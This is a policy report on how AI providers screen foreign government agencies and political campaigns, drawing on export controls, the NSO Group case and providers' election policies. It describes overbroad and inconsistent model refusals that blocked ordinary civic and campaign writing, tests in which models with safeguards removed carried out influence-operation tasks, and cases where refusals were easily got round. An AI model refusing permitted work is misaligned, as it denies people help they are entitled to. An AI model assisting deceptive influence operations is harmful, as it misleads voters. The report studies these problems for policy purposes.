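One licence exception lets exporters send many controlled items to agencies of cooperating governments, mostly NATO members and a few other partners, without applying for a licence. The exception depends on whether the country is an ally, not on whether its courts could stop an abusive police force.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to sort countries for AI exports. It would have set worldwide tiers for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, including the control category for model weights.

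A customer who uses a hosted model never receives the weights, and BIS has long held that running software on a remote server for a foreign customer is generally not an export of the software. The government can still intervene directly, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models. But in most sales of AI access to a foreign ministry, no official reviews the buyer, so the provider has to do it.

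### Questions about the buyer's laws, courts and record

In September 2020, the US State Department published voluntary advice for companies in almost this position, according to department statements quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). The advice covers sales of products and services that could be used for surveillance to foreign governments or private buyers close to them. It was meant especially for sales that need no licence.

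Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) describes the advice in detail. The checks on the buyer amount roughly to the following questions.

- **Laws.** Do written laws say when the government may intercept messages or obtain stored data? Can the public read them, and are they specific? Do any laws punish people for their opinions, or force companies to hand over data without safeguards?
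- **Courts.** Does an independent court or similar body oversee surveillance? Does the government follow its surveillance laws in practice?
- **Record.** Has this particular agency gone after journalists, minorities or critics? Has it misused similar products before? If it isn't a security service, how closely does it work with one?
- **The sale.** Is the stated user likely to be the only one? Will the agency pass the work to contractors? Has the government supplied such products to other abusive governments?

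The State Department suggests consulting its annual human rights reports, the press, local organisations and the US embassy for answers. Reviewers should look at the specific agency where possible, not just the country. A red flag doesn't by itself end a sale, which is sensible because some of the listed flags, such as laws requiring companies to store data inside the country, are common in democracies.

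This advice covers language models. One factor is whether a product can analyse data to reach sensitive conclusions about identifiable people, whatever its designers intended. Another is whether other suppliers offer the same thing, as they do for many models.

The European Union's rule is binding but much narrower. Under Article 5 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, a company that knows its surveillance product is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations must tell its national authority, even if the product isn't on the EU's control list. The authority then decides whether the export needs a licence.

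Two definitions limit the rule. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that the product must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, which excludes a general-purpose model. The exporter must also know of the intended misuse, not merely that misuse is possible, but it has to take steps to find out and can't deliberately stay ignorant. The guidelines also say that ordinary cameras combined with AI could count as a surveillance product when the system is taken as a whole. So a contractor that builds a dossier-writing tool on a language model might have to notify its government, while the company that supplies the model probably wouldn't.

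Companies have made little use of the rule. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in October 2024 that exporters seemed unsure how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the final guidelines contained none. SIPRI also found it unclear whether facial recognition counts as covert when the cameras are in plain view. The same doubt applies to a model that reads public social media posts.

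A licence requirement also doesn't guarantee a refusal. The European Commission recorded 487 denials in 2024 across all dual-use goods, compared with 18,549 individual licences. Officials may be lenient, or exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal. But according to a summary by the Balkan Civil Society Development Network, Human Rights Watch (2026) found sales of interception systems and intrusion software from Bulgaria and Poland to countries such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Both kinds of product are on the EU control list, so national authorities presumably approved the sales.

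### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. It sold only to government agencies, for fighting crime and terrorism, and Israel's defence ministry had to license each export. NSO also said it vetted customers itself. In a 2021 transparency report, it wrote that it had turned down more than $300 million in sales over human rights concerns and had cut off five customers since 2016 for misuse.

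Outside investigators repeatedly found that Pegasus had been used against people who should not have been targets. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced an attempted attack on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, to Pegasus. It later found that journalists and lawyers in Mexico had been targeted. In 2021 Amnesty International and a group of news organisations reported that a leaked list of possible targets included the numbers of journalists and politicians in many countries. Forensic tests found traces of Pegasus on dozens of phones. The United States put NSO on the Entity List that November.

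The Polish case comes closest to combining the two kinds of customer this report covers, governments and political campaigns. Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone dozens of times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's parliamentary election campaign. Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU, so a screen based on alliances would have approved it.

NSO didn't fail to identify its customers. They were real police forces and intelligence agencies, as they claimed. Its vetting failed for other reasons.

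The permitted purpose was too vague. A government that regards a reporter as a criminal can honestly tell a supplier that it uses the product against crime. A term forbidding use against journalists or opposition candidates without a court order would have left less room for interpretation.

NSO said it couldn't see whom its customers targeted and investigated mainly when someone complained. How much it could see is disputed. Filings from a lawsuit by WhatsApp, unsealed in 2024, described a system in which the customer entered a phone number and NSO's technology carried out most of the remaining steps. They also showed that NSO had by then disconnected ten customers for abuse, though this came after the hacking.

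The vetting also lacked an independent reviewer. NSO earned money from each sale it approved, and the Israeli government had diplomatic reasons to license sales to countries it wanted better relations with. A second reviewer adds less protection when it also benefits from the sale.

An AI provider that hosts its model and keeps monitoring switched on can see more of what its customers do than NSO said it could. It also has more need to look, because outsiders are less likely to find the evidence. Pegasus left traces on victims' phones that Citizen Lab could examine, but an activist whom a language model has profiled from public posts has no such traces to show. The State Department advises sellers to set up secure channels for outsiders to report misuse, but few people could report a profile they don't know exists. Unless an insider leaks, the provider's own monitoring may be the only way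 to discover the abuse.

### Export-style checks at AI companies

Anthropic adopted an ownership rule in September 2025, a few weeks before BIS issued its own. It had already refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China. The new rule also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with their home country's intelligence services.

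The rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, which a check on location would miss. It doesn't depend on whether BIS has listed the parent, so the trade truce didn't affect it. But a company that is 49% Chinese-owned passes the ownership test even if its Chinese shareholder makes all the decisions, unless Anthropic notices the control some other way. The rule also has little to do with how governments behave. An abusive interior ministry in a country Anthropic serves passes because it has no foreign owner.

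OpenAI uses something closer to an export licence, where the default is a restriction and the customer has to apply to have it lifted. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals and companies verify who they are to get help with work that its models might otherwise refuse because it resembles hacking. OpenAI had announced a similar programme for biology in 2025, offering vetted institutions a less restricted version of GPT-5 for work such as defence against biological attacks.

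A provider could treat surveillance the same way. Its models would by default decline to build profiles of large numbers of named people for any customer, and an agency that wanted this for a lawful investigation would have to apply and show its legal authority. The passport office, which never needs the feature, would face no extra checks, and the burden of explaining would fall on the customer. The weakness is that credentials are better evidence in cybersecurity than in policing. A verified employee of a hospital's security team probably does defend the hospital, but verifying that someone works for the secret police doesn't show that they won't abuse the profiles.

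#### The proposed duty on cloud companies

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes what the Commerce Department's draft rules of January 2024 would have required of cloud companies. Providers would have to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, and identify each account's beneficial owners. The rules would also cover resellers. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the provider would have to report details such as the computing power used and the customer's security practices. The government could then order the provider to close the accounts of malicious hackers or block customers from certain countries.

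Cloud companies had reason to worry about having to check facts that only the customer knows. Allies worried because the scheme would give the US government information about their companies and the power to cut them off. Some French experts warned that it could reinforce American dominance of AI.

The proposal appears to have stalled since President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for its reporting duty. The identification duty could return without it, because that duty rests on an order Trump signed in January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers broke into US government networks.

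The Bureau of Industry and Security is pursuing part of the same goal in a different way. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that will supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, and any that later start serving such companies need a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

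This could catch a Chinese company renting a data centre in Malaysia to train a model. Like Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, it would miss a ministry that only uses a finished model. The 2024 draft rules would at least have required a record of the ministry's name.

### An interior ministry buys "document analysis"

Suppose a cloud reseller asks a US provider for 400 accounts for a foreign interior ministry. The order form lists the purpose as "document analysis". Interior ministries often run passport offices and civil registries as well as the police, so the ministry could use the accounts to read handwritten birth certificates or to sort through activists' messages.

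Resellers can conceal where a product is really going. Internet-monitoring equipment made by the US company Blue Coat reached Syria through a distributor in Dubai, which had told Blue Coat that the equipment was for Iraq and Afghanistan. Pro Justice reports that the distributor agreed in 2013 to pay a $2.8 million penalty. The State Department advises making resellers do their own human rights checks, but Blue Coat's experience suggests that a provider should also hear directly from the end user.

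The provider could sort the ministry into one of three tiers. In the ordinary tier, the ministry gets the same terms and automated monitoring as any business. In the enhanced tier, a senior manager has to approve the sale, the contract names the office that will use the model and its purpose, data retention stays on, and trained staff review a sample of the traffic. In the last tier, the provider refuses the sale.

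| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign | Tier if the warning sign remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which office will use it? | The civil registry | Police intelligence, or no named office | Enhanced |
| What are the documents? | Application forms and regulations | Seized phones, social media posts or informants' reports | Enhanced |
| What should the model produce? | Summaries and completed database fields | Profiles or rankings of named people | Refuse, unless a court has authorised each case |
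| Who can inspect the office's work? | A court or an independent data regulator | Nobody outside the ministry | Enhanced for a registry, refuse for police intelligence |
| What is the office's record? | No credible reports of abuse | Credible reports that it used similar tools on journalists or opponents | Refuse |
| Who else will have access? | Only the named office | The reseller won't say, or the ministry plans to share the accounts | Refuse until it answers |
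| How will the model run? | On the provider's or cloud company's servers, with monitoring | With monitoring off, or on the ministry's own network | Enhanced for a registry, refuse for police intelligence |

If the ministry says its civil registry wants to digitise 300,000 old birth records, the provider can check that the registry exists, ask for an official contact there, and put it in the ordinary tier. This might take a few emails. If the country has a poor human rights record, the provider might still accept the registry, but in the enhanced tier, because people there need birth certificates too. The provider should be warier if the records list religion or ethnicity, since a government could use a searchable version to find members of a minority.

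A police unit investigating human trafficking might want to translate messages from seized phones. If a judge has to approve each seizure and the unit accepts monitoring, the enhanced tier makes sense. The contract could limit the accounts to open cases and forbid searches for people's political or religious views.

But suppose the user is a public security directorate that wants to analyse "open-source material". The minister personally approves its surveillance, and local reporters say it tracked demonstrators last year. No single answer proves that the directorate will misuse the model, but together they leave the provider with no outside check to rely on, so the provider should refuse access.

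The ministry can lie, so the provider has to keep checking after the sale. If the supposed registry stops uploading birth certificates and starts asking which of 2,000 people attended a rally, the provider can suspend the accounts the same day and ask for an explanation. This only works if someone can see the traffic. When a cloud company hosts the model, the provider may have to require that company to do the monitoring, as Anthropic did with AWS for some of its models. The State Department also advises sellers to repeat their checks before renewing a licence and after major political changes in the buyer's country, which presumably include a cancelled election.

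These checks rest on a company's judgement about another country's institutions, and a ministry could reasonably resent that. Publishing the questions would help, since ministries could see that every police force gets the same ones. Letting a refused ministry reapply if it accepts outside inspection would also help. The provider will still make mistakes, and wrongly refusing an anti-trafficking unit may delay help for victims.

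### How far the export model carries over

Customer screening depends on four conditions, and AI providers have the biggest advantage over exporters in one of them, the ability to see what the customer does. Once equipment has shipped, an exporter may never learn who ends up with it. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. The State Department recommended cloud access over installation on the buyer's premises because the seller can end access if the buyer misuses the product. A provider that installs its model on a ministry's own network gives up most of that advantage, and should then screen as strictly as if it were exporting equipment.

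Export lists help somewhat to predict misuse, because many of them record what a buyer has already done. But governments are slow to add names. NSO had been selling Pegasus for years before the United States listed it, and a newly formed agency or contractor has no record. The lists also reflect foreign policy, so a friendly government's police may be left off for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

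Refusing to sell AI may achieve less than refusing to sell rare equipment. A government that can't get a particular chipmaking machine may have to wait years for another, while one that loses access to a hosted model can switch to a different model, as Mali did. The refusal still delays the government, perhaps leaves it with a somewhat worse model, and keeps the provider's staff from helping to run the system.

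The two systems differ most on the legal condition. An exporter can tell an angry foreign minister that US law forbids the sale, and it can ask BIS to decide a doubtful case. An AI provider selling access that needs no licence can do neither, though it can expect its own government not to punish it for turning down a foreign police force.

A provider's government might back its refusal to sell abroad, but the provider can't expect that backing when the government is itself the customer. A US company's sale to a US agency isn't an export, so no licensing officer reviews it, and the State Department's advice covers only sales to foreign buyers. Its questions about laws, courts and past conduct would work just as well for an American police intelligence unit, but a provider that asked them would be acting on its own authority.

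## Setting and enforcing rules for campaigns

The main AI providers run few of the checks on campaigns that banks and exporters run on their customers. They publish rules for how any customer may use their products in elections, then look for requests that break those rules.

### What the main providers allow

The companies disagree about whether honest campaigning needs limits. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* contain the strictest rule, which bans using the company's image generator for a political campaign or to try to influence an election. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also ban political campaigning, but define it narrowly enough to allow many campaign uses. Anthropic objects only to deception, intimidation and interference with voting. Google seems to take a similar view. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarises Google's rules in *Google Generative AI Prohibited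 Use Policy* as banning impersonation and false claims about elections.

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers xAI's Grok models, has no clause on elections or campaigns. Some of its general rules, such as the bans on fabricated endorsements and on showing a person in a false light, would still apply to campaign tricks. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using its Llama 3 models for disinformation or impersonation, but anyone can download the models and run them privately. Meta can't see what people do with them, so the policy gives an email address where outsiders can report violations.

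The penalties would hurt some campaigns much more than others. A campaign that loses its licence for Llama 3 still has the model, but repeated violations of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* can lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account, which for a small campaign may also hold its email and donor list.

| Provider | What campaigns may do | What the provider bans | Stated penalty |
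|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Write memos and speeches, do research, analyse data, translate | Scaled messaging, automated outreach, choosing who gets which message, public chatbots | Restricted or lost access, with an appeal |
| Anthropic | Create campaign content and run chatbots that disclose they are AI | Fake personas, hidden sponsors, undisclosed fakes of candidates, lies about voting | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |
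| Google | Create campaign content that doesn't deceive | Impersonation, false claims about elections, passing off AI content as human work | Notice, then restrictions for repeat violations, with an appeal |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | Anything the general rules allow | Deceptive impersonation, fabricated endorsements, fake accounts | Up to suspension or termination |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Anything the general rules allow | Disinformation, impersonation, fake engagement | Loss of the licence |
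| Midjourney | Nothing | Any image for a campaign or meant to influence an election | Suspension or permanent ban |

Midjourney's total ban is harder to apply than it looks. ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines* points out that the company doesn't define a political campaign or say what counts as influencing an election. A newspaper cartoonist could break the rule without working for a campaign. The company also doesn't commit to a particular appeals process. In 2024, it blocked all images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the presidential election. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes its chief executive, David Holz, telling users, "I don't really care about political speech." That attitude is easier to maintain for a company that sells image generation mostly to artists than for one whose chatbot people use for all kinds of writing.

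Because the rules differ so much, a campaign that ChatGPT turns down can try Grok the same afternoon.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. It covers text, audio and images.

A volunteer who handles the computers for a city council campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise a poll, plan events, work out a budget and draft the candidate's speech. She may not use it to turn the speech into a different email for each of twelve neighbourhoods, even if she reads and approves each one before it goes out. She also may not ask it which voters on the campaign's list should get a message about housing, connect it to the software that sends the campaign's texts, or use it to run a chatbot on the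 candidate's website. The same limits apply to a neighbour with no connection to the campaign.

The campaign may still analyse data for its own planning. For example, Axios reports that Republican strategists use AI to scan social media for shifts in public opinion. OpenAI's rule seems to permit that unless the campaign uses the results to decide which individuals get which message.

OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That supports a temporary rule, but the company gives no date or condition for lifting it. Mozilla Foundation's *A simple experiment by Mozilla generated targeted campaign materials, despite OpenAI's prohibition* (2024) quotes an earlier, different reason from January 2024, when OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and would not allow campaign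 applications until it knew more.

Later research supports some parts of the rule better than others. Conversations with a chatbot moved people's views by several points, which is a reason for caution about public campaign chatbots. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little, so less evidence supports the ban on segmented messages.

The line is easier to defend as a limit on volume, because someone has to give each speech, while software can send 20,000 different texts overnight. But when a user asks ChatGPT for one email, the request usually doesn't show whether the campaign will send it to 30 volunteers or 30,000 voters. OpenAI adds to the confusion by listing campaign emails among its examples of banned uses while allowing "everyday writing" in its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

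OpenAI restricts some election images without needing to know the user's purpose. Since October 2026, it has produced cartoons instead of photorealistic images when users request pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting. This still allows satire but makes the images much harder to pass off as evidence. OpenAI has also refused to run political ads in ChatGPT during this election cycle.

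### How Anthropic loosened its rules

Anthropic's early rules were stricter than OpenAI's are now. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), published that February, Anthropic wrote that it was taking a cautious approach because generative AI was still relatively new. It banned political campaigning and lobbying outright. Candidates could not build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use Claude for targeted campaigns.

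The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect that June went further and forbade users to advocate for any "particular political candidate, party, issue or position", ask for votes or donations, or lobby officials. Read literally, it barred a nurse from using Claude to write to her senator about hospital funding.

*U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes how Anthropic enforced the ban. Software looked for violations and people audited its results. The company also adjusted prompts in its own app, reviewed what its API customers were building, and worked with Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions to detect misuse by their customers. It normally warned a customer first. It suspended accounts only in extreme cases, after a person had reviewed the evidence to rule out a false alarm.

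In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would drop the general ban from 15 September. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that users had told the company the old rules were too broad and hindered legitimate research and writing. The new rules targeted deception and disruption instead. They kept one restriction on honest campaigns, a ban on using individual profiles or data to personalise vote or campaign targeting.

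That restriction is also gone from the current version of the policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms. Anthropic has expanded its rules on deception. Users may not hide who paid for a political message, run a network of news sites that pretend to be independent of one another, or plant misleading material for search engines and AI systems to find. Some privacy rules still limit targeting, such as the ban on monitoring people's online activity without their consent. But a campaign appears to be allowed to send its farm policy to a list of farmers, or to run a chatbot for voters if the chatbot discloses that it is an AI, both of which OpenAI bans.

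Anthropic's approach applies to deception whether or not the person responsible has registered as a campaign, which fits the evidence on who does the most harmful deceiving. It also requires better detection by the company, because software can recognise an appeal to vote for someone far more easily than it can recognise a false claim or a misnamed sponsor.

#### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports tests of two Claude models on 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. The appropriate response was to help with the legitimate requests and decline the harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600.

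The models did worse in longer simulated conversations, in which someone tried to run an influence operation step by step with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Sonnet 4.6's 10% failure rate is a problem because someone who is refused can try again.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run such an operation without a human prompting them. With their safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

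The 600-prompt result is good evidence that the models can distinguish clearly deceptive campaign requests from clearly legitimate ones. Harder cases depend on facts outside the prompt. "Write a fundraising email for Jane Alvarez" is legitimate from her treasurer and fraudulent from someone who plans to keep the money, and no model can tell the two apart without knowing who is asking. Anthropic also wrote and graded these tests itself, though the figures don't include the monitoring it adds once the models are in use.

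### What enforcement has caught and missed

OpenAI was stopping political uses of ChatGPT by the spring of 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports a dispute between OpenAI and FiscalNote, a Washington company, over how FiscalNote had described two products. One, VoterVoice, helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to the other, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on improving their emails. OpenAI also told Semafor that it was building software to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text.

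That software evidently wasn't stopping much by August. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for messages urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump and young city dwellers to vote for Biden, and ChatGPT wrote them immediately. The Mozilla Foundation ran a similar test on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its plans for that year's elections. A researcher with an ordinary paid subscription produced personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, using no special tricks.

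OpenAI did act against a more visible target later that month, when it suspended the start-up Delphi. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't coordinate that spending with a candidate). The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* adds that the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. So the suspension punished the developer but delayed the super PAC only until it could find another model.

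Dean.Bot was easy to catch because it was public and newspapers wrote about it, but customers that get no press coverage matter more for enforcement.

#### The Washington Post's findings in 2026

The most detailed look at how OpenAI's rule works in practice is a Washington Post investigation, which Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes at length. The Post searched campaign finance filings and found that 39 candidates for Congress had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and that around 30 political action committees and parties had reported payments to the company. Two candidates wrote in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI forbids. Another candidate disclosed using AI to personalise political messages or make synthetic media, without naming the software.

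A payment doesn't show that a campaign broke the rules, because most of what campaigns do with ChatGPT is allowed. It also doesn't show how much the campaign used it. The Republican National Committee, the largest political customer, paid roughly $9,700. That might cover a few dozen office subscriptions or, at a hypothetical price of $10 for 750,000 words, more than 14 million texts of 50 words each.

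The count is almost certainly too low. Federal candidates have to itemise payments to a supplier only once they total more than $200 in an election cycle, and a $20 monthly subscription takes eleven months to exceed that. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use such tools to write to voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said people mostly use AI for emails, scripts and ad copy, but nobody wants to announce it. Voters tend to trust a message less when they know AI wrote it.

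The Post also tested ChatGPT. In late July and early August, reporters asked it for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they repeated the prompt around the start of September, ChatGPT refused, saying it couldn't write political fundraising messages for a specific demographic group. OpenAI may have tightened the model in between, but that wouldn't explain why ChatGPT sometimes wrote an email soliciting donations to a particular candidate and then refused the same request later that day.

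Inconsistent refusals don't stop many people. If ChatGPT randomly refused half of all requests for a campaign email, a volunteer who tried three times would get the email in seven cases out of eight. A volunteer who assumed the first refusal was the rule would give up, so the rule most hurts the campaigns that try to follow it.

These tests are weaker evidence about OpenAI's other defence, which is to look for patterns across an account and restrict it afterwards. A reporter who asks for a handful of emails isn't sending anything at scale, and OpenAI might well have caught a customer who generated 50,000. But the two candidates who named advertising as their purpose did so in a public document, which is where the Post found them.

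### How campaign use escapes the rules

Much campaign use of AI never appears under a campaign's name. Digiday describes BattlegroundAI, a start-up that built its service on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and offered small campaigns unlimited messages for $19 a month. Other vendors sell systems that text with voters. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), one vendor says it gives campaigns "a trained AI employee" that can answer questions about police reform or taxes. Campaign filings show these services only as payments to a vendor.

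OpenAI tightened its rules on intermediaries in November 2026 by requiring approval for businesses that resell direct access to its models. It exempts applications that only use the models to power their own features, which describes nearly every campaign tool, so the company has to identify campaign vendors from how they use the models. A single account that produces near-identical appeals for dozens of candidates is a fairly clear sign, as is a surge in traffic that starts shortly before a primary and ends the day after.

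Consultants also expect campaigns to hand AI-made material to super PACs as the election gets closer. In the Post's article, Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who now runs a consultancy, compared this to negative advertising, which candidates already leave to outside groups because voters find it distasteful. OpenAI's rule binds super PACs as well as candidates, so a banned use would still be banned, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for it. If campaigns do this, candidates' own accounts should contain little AI material while groups that few voters have heard of publish more and more of it on their behalf. So far this is a forecast by people in the business, and nobody has measured it. A rule that applied only to registered campaigns would make the move much more attractive, since outside groups could then do what candidates couldn't.

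Campaigners also complain that the lines between permitted and prohibited uses make no sense. Wilson gave the example of early-childhood education, where ChatGPT may help a campaign work out its position but may not write the social media post that announces it. One reason to treat the post differently is that it reaches voters and software can produce many versions of it. That reason isn't very satisfying to someone who wants only one post, since the candidate can read the same words, also drafted by ChatGPT, to a million people on a livestream. OpenAI could fix part of the problem by prohibiting campaigns from generating more than a set number of versions of a message. A limit of, say, 50 would be arbitrary too, but a volunteer could follow it and software could check it.

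People are less likely to accept a rule they find arbitrary if nobody explains decisions to them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that when Stanford researchers looked at ten leading developers in 2023, all ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when they did. Practice has improved since then, and OpenAI and Google both offer appeals. But if a chatbot writes an email for a campaign in the morning and refuses to write the same one in the afternoon, the campaign can't tell whether it broke a rule and has no decision to appeal.

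Before 2025, Anthropic made the opposite mistake, with rules so broad that they covered ordinary civic writing. This mistake is harder to notice from outside, because people usually just write the text themselves when a model refuses. Providers could look for it by sampling refusals as well as violations.

### A registered tier for campaigns

Providers could ask campaigns to register with them. A campaign would give its name, its registration number with the election authority, a contact person, and a list of its consultants. The provider would keep a record of what the campaign's accounts generate and promise a quick human review if its software flagged one of the accounts.

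Google and OpenAI have both used similar arrangements. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) explains that Google requires political advertisers to complete verification and disclose synthetic content. Each election ad must show who paid for it, and Google puts the ads in a public report. OpenAI once required developers to register every application they built on its models. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and about two weeks later it dropped registration and relied on monitoring instead. Presumably the reviews had become too slow for the number of applications. Far fewer campaigns than developers would need to register, but most would do so in the same few months.

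Registration would help most when something goes wrong. Suppose a provider's software suspends a campaign's account on the Friday before a Tuesday election because the campaign has produced 3,000 versions of a text message. If the campaign is registered, a reviewer can phone its treasurer, learn that it was translating polling-place reminders for different precincts, check this against the record, and restore the account that evening. Otherwise, the campaign has to fill in an appeal form and hope that someone reads it by Monday. Even a fairly accurate screen will mostly flag innocent campaigns, so most of these calls would probably clear the campaign.

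The record would help in other disputes too. If a fake video of an opponent appears, a campaign could use the record to show that nobody had made the video with its account. This wouldn't prove that the campaign didn't make the video, because it could have used another company's model.

Registration would do little to help providers find the front groups, foreign operators and lone consultants they most need to catch. Public filings already identify many of the campaigns that would register. OpenAI could find the roughly 70 candidates, committees and parties in the Post's count without asking them for anything. But most political use of AI is probably outside that group, since 57% of political consultants in a survey the Post cites used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier.

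Campaigns would also need a reason to join. If registering brings only closer monitoring, a sensible campaign manager will keep using a personal subscription. A provider could offer something in return, such as permission to run a labelled chatbot or to make videos of the campaign's own candidate. OpenAI could handle this through its existing procedure for granting "case-by-case exceptions" to some of its rules, which considers the partner, the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply, although its example is national security work. But the more valuable the permission, the more it disadvantages newcomers who haven't yet registered a committee, and the more power the provider has over who gets the best tools.

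The record itself creates a risk for campaigns. It would contain rival candidates' draft attacks, private polling and strategy, and the company holding it may care how the election turns out. A court could order the company to hand it over, or a hacker could steal it. A provider that keeps such records would need to store them separately, limit which staff can read them, and delete them soon after the result is final.

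Free, voluntary registration seems worth offering, provided a first-time candidate can complete it in a day and ordinary drafting stays open to everyone, registered or not. But it would be a poor way to police campaigns. Mandatory checks are better applied to vendors, because there are fewer of them, they stay in business between elections, and those that send messages know how many they send and for whom. A provider could require any company that generates political messages for several clients to name those clients and keep records of each one's traffic. This would reach some of the hidden use without requiring council candidates to register before getting help with a speech.

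### Extra access for election offices and voting-machine makers

Providers do use identity to give some election customers more access than other customers get. Election offices and voting machine makers have to defend their systems against hackers, and the models best at finding security flaws are the ones providers restrict most.

Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially planned to offer security products to registered makers of voting systems and to brief state election officials on the available tools. By 20 October, OpenAI had extended the offer to give state election authorities and manufacturers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission free special access to its models for cyber defence, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. Google gives free security tools to election officials,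 campaigns and journalists, whom it calls "high-risk users", meaning that attackers are likely to target them. According to Richardson, these tools include a programme with access to an advanced model that finds and fixes software flaws. It is reasonable for one company to protect campaigns as potential victims and for another to treat them in its rules as potential sources of mass messaging.

Screening by identity works better for voting machine manufacturers than for campaigns. The provider can identify manufacturers from the Election Assistance Commission's list instead of judging for itself. A manufacturer that asks a model to attack a voting machine is most likely testing its own product, while the same request from an unknown account would be alarming. Manufacturers also want to identify themselves to the provider, because that is how they get access.

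One risk of this arrangement is that an employee could leak a list of unpatched flaws in voting machines, which would be valuable to anyone who wanted to disrupt or discredit an election. Providers can reduce this risk by giving access to named people instead of whole organisations and by keeping monitoring on. Election offices can also abuse their position, for example by wrongly striking voters off the rolls, but a tool for finding software flaws gives them little help with that, and the ordinary rules against voter suppression still apply.

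OpenAI announced the wider access two weeks before the midterms. That left states little chance of fixing a serious flaw in their voting machines, because changes to certified equipment generally need testing first, but election offices could still work on securing their websites and registration databases. OpenAI was also working with election services vendors. This group is less clearly defined than the registered manufacturers, so OpenAI has to decide which vendors qualify.

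## Setting terms for governments and holding them to the terms

AI providers already give some government customers special terms, mostly looser than those for everyone else. Enforcing the remaining limits is harder than setting them. A provider can quickly suspend a campaign's account, but an army can run the model where the provider can't monitor it, switch to another supplier, and punish a provider that refuses its demands.

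### Looser terms for selected agencies

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected US agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Its rules against censorship, weapons design and malicious hacking still applied. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. By then the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers.

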